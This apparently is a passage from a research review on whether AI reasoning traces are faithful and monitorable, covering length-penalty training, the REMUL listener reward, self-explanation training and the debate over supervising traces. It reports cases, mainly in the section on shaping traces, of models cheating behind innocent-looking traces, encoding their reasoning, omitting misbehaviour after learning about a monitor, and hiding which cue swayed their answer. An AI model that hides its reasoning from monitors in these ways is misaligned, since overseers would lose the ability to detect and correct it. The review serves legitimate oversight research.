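The cue raised the number of A answers by 40, so it accounts for at least 40 of the 60, or two thirds. The monitor should flag at least that share. It flagged half, so it scores ½ ÷ ⅔ = 0.75 on this part, out of a maximum of 1. It left unflagged 90% of the attempts without the cue and 90% of those that resisted it, and the geometric mean of these rates is 0.9. The monitorability score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The calculation can't identify which answers the cue caused, so some of the 30 flagged answers that count as successes may have had another cause.

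### Training for shorter traces

Developers often train models to write less, because long traces are slow and expensive. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three methods of doing this, all using reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The first cuts off every attempt at a fixed length, so an unfinished attempt earns no reward. The second rewards correct attempts that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The third puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for writing more or less than that. The table gives faithfulness scores in per cent.

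| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| Fixed cut-off | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Reward for being shorter than other attempts | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. The fixed cut-off reduced it least, and shortened two models' traces by 42% and 29% without affecting their faithfulness. Shorter traces can't be the main cause of the drop, since Qwen3-8B became more faithful when its traces shrank by 65%, and Olmo3 was least faithful with its longest target.

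The better explanation is that the trained models gave less consistent answers to the same question. No trace can help a predictor guess an answer that varies from one attempt to the next. Changes in consistency had a rank correlation of 0.87 with changes in faithfulness, compared with 0.46 for changes in length. Before training, Olmo3 predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and for almost nobody else. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it also predicted diabetes in about half of its attempts for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal levels. Its traces still listed glucose as the main factor.

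Whether this counts as unfaithfulness is debatable. An erratic model could describe its reasoning accurately each time and still get a low score, because its reasoning on one question is a poor guide to its reasoning on the next. Either way, the traces give an overseer little help in predicting how the model will behave.

That objection applies less to one finding. When the change to the question changed the model's answer, predictions made with the original models' traces were 2 to 3 points less accurate than predictions made without a trace. In one example, two patients differed only in genetic risk, and Olmo3 answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Its trace for the first patient had dismissed genetic risk as minor. All three predictors that read this trace got the second answer wrong, while all three that had not read it got it right. Training for shorter traces increased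 this loss of accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 cases.

Monitorability declined less. When the cue was information about the user's own opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original model, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's views. With misleading cues in medical questions, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target every model's score fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score, for instance, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

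The largest drops came where traces had shortened most relative to the same model's original length. Some models stopped mentioning the cue. Others mentioned it only as confirmation of a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C)", which gives a monitor no reason to suspect that the cue determined the answer. Several models also became easier to sway, by up to 15 percentage points, which the monitorability score doesn't measure.

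Solution-guided traces can be even more compressed, and experts' write-ups are often short too. Models that imitate such texts may also stop mentioning what influenced their answers, but this is only a guess, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues used length rewards, not imitation.

### Rewarding traces that other models can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL, an attempt to train for faithfulness directly. A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. The researchers cut the trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three "listener" models continue from each point without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns a reward each time a listener reaches the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

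This reward alone made the speaker less accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers worked badly because the two rewards interfered with each other. REMUL therefore uses a separate round of supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, with a loss that excludes the trace.

The table gives averages over four reasoning tests for Qwen3-14B. "Cites the hint" is the percentage of cases in which the model changed its answer after a user's suggestion and the trace records this. "Needs the trace" is higher when the model can't answer correctly from only part of its trace, and "affected by mistakes" is higher when errors inserted into the trace change the outcome. These last two scores range from 0 to 1.

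| Training | Accuracy | Cites the hint | Needs the trace | Affected by mistakes | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| Reward for right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 | 91.1 |
| Reward for listeners' agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 94.7 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 | 94.1 |
| Reward for citing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 | – |

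REMUL improved every measure, but not by much. One of the four tests has 120 questions, so its gain of 2.6 points in citing hints amounts to about three answers at most. The gains are more convincing taken together, because they recur across tests and in a second speaker model. Legibility, scored by a model, improved by less than one point out of 100, and people might not notice the difference.

By the "needs the trace" score, the speaker depended on more of its trace after training, which suggests that it didn't just learn to announce its answer early. But agreement shows only that a trace leads readers to the answer, and an argument made up afterwards for a known answer could do that too.

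Most of the gain in citing hints disappeared when the listeners were three copies of the speaker. A model can usually continue its own traces easily, so this result suggests that being easy to continue is not enough to make them faithful.

### Explanations with no fixed right answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded explanations that a model writes after answering. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. Suppose Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wanted to be helpful. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if inserting "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", and leave it out if the answer stays the same. The model earned a reward whenever its explanation followed this rule.

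Before training, the words that changed an answer had almost no correlation with the words its explanation mentioned. Training raised the correlation to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The method also seemed to work for a user's stated opinions, but the paper prints the same two scores for this experiment and a different one, so the figures are doubtful. A model trained on one kind of insertion learned little or nothing about the other.

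In the other experiment, supervised fine-tuning taught the models to say "yes" or "no" when asked if an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at it, but their explanations still left out the insertion and often claimed that it had made no difference. A model can therefore have information about its own behaviour that it doesn't put into an explanation. The training examples contained no explanations, so the experiment didn't test whether imitation can teach disclosure.

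Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training, which insertions mattered. As training changed a model, some of these records may have become wrong, and part of the gain may come from answers that drifted to match them. More generally, whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model, so nobody can write a set of faithful explanations in advance and reuse it for other models. An expert's solution can be valid and legible before any model sees it, but it can't be faithful until a model reasons that way. A model's own earlier traces may also no longer be faithful after further training changes it.

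### The dispute over shaping traces

Fine-tuning on written reasoning always shapes how a model's traces look, and researchers disagree about whether developers should do this on purpose. Supporters point out that a model's outputs reveal little about the process behind them. If the model's answer partly depends on the trace, training on the trace may change *why* the model acts as it does. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes several methods that made answers depend more on the written steps. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness can also serve as training objectives. For example, a developer could find the factor that the model called decisive in its trace, change that factor in the question, and reward the model if its new answer is consistent with the original trace.

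The argument against supervising traces is that a trace is useful to overseers only as long as nobody has trained it to look a particular way. Puduppully and colleagues attribute this view to Korbak and colleagues and to Shah and Dragan, and list experiments that support it. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to cheat while producing innocent-looking traces. In another study, models penalised for using certain phrases learned to encode their reasoning. Haskins and colleagues found that models fine-tuned only on documents about a monitor began to leave their misbehaviour out of their traces.

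The last row of the REMUL table shows a milder version of the same problem. Rewarding the model for citing hints made it cite them far more often, but its answers depended less on its traces and its accuracy fell. A developer who tracked only the rewarded measure would have concluded that the model had become much more honest. Rewarding a model when its trace predicts or determines its answer seems safer than rewarding it for what its trace discloses, although a model might learn to game that reward too.

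Some people who favour shaping traces would do it only early in training and for important purposes, and only by selecting among traces the model already writes, not by training on rewritten ones. On that view, human-written solutions are an extreme case, because someone else wrote every word and the model never used any of it to reach an answer. Unguided traces filtered for correct answers are the mildest case. STaR's retries and other solution-guided traces fall in between, because the model chose the words but already had the answer. This ordering is reasonable, but researchers have not yet shown that faithfulness follows it.

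### Testing each link separately

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list the links it depends on and state whether researchers have tested each one. The links run from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict. Their own experiment with false expert endorsements, in which the monitor made no mistakes, supports only the last link. Although 73% of the traces mentioned the expert, seven attempts to find where the endorsement acted inside the model failed, and the researchers did not test whether the answers depended on the traces. A university could use this monitor to flag swayed answers from a tutoring model in similar cases, but the experiment would not justify presenting the traces to students as an account of how the model reached its answers.

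Their other experiment shows how a developer might improve the traces when the problem is the reviewers' skill. In one case, a model produced an analysis in which null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury of three models accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so no overflow can occur. A human expert with the same material rejected it. Across the three models in the study, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Clearer or more faithful traces would not have helped much, because the jury already had the code and the reference answer but lacked the skill to use them.

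A fair comparison of human-written and self-generated traces would also need to test each link. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each kind of trace for the same problems, then insert mistakes into the traces the copies write to see if the answers change. They could give the copies misleading hints to see what the traces leave out, and use both people and models as monitors. The two sets of training traces should have similar lengths, since shortening alone can affect these scores. The test problems would also have to be too long for the model to solve without writing. Otherwise it might ignore its own traces regardless of who wrote the training traces, as the model trained on swapped traces seems to have done.
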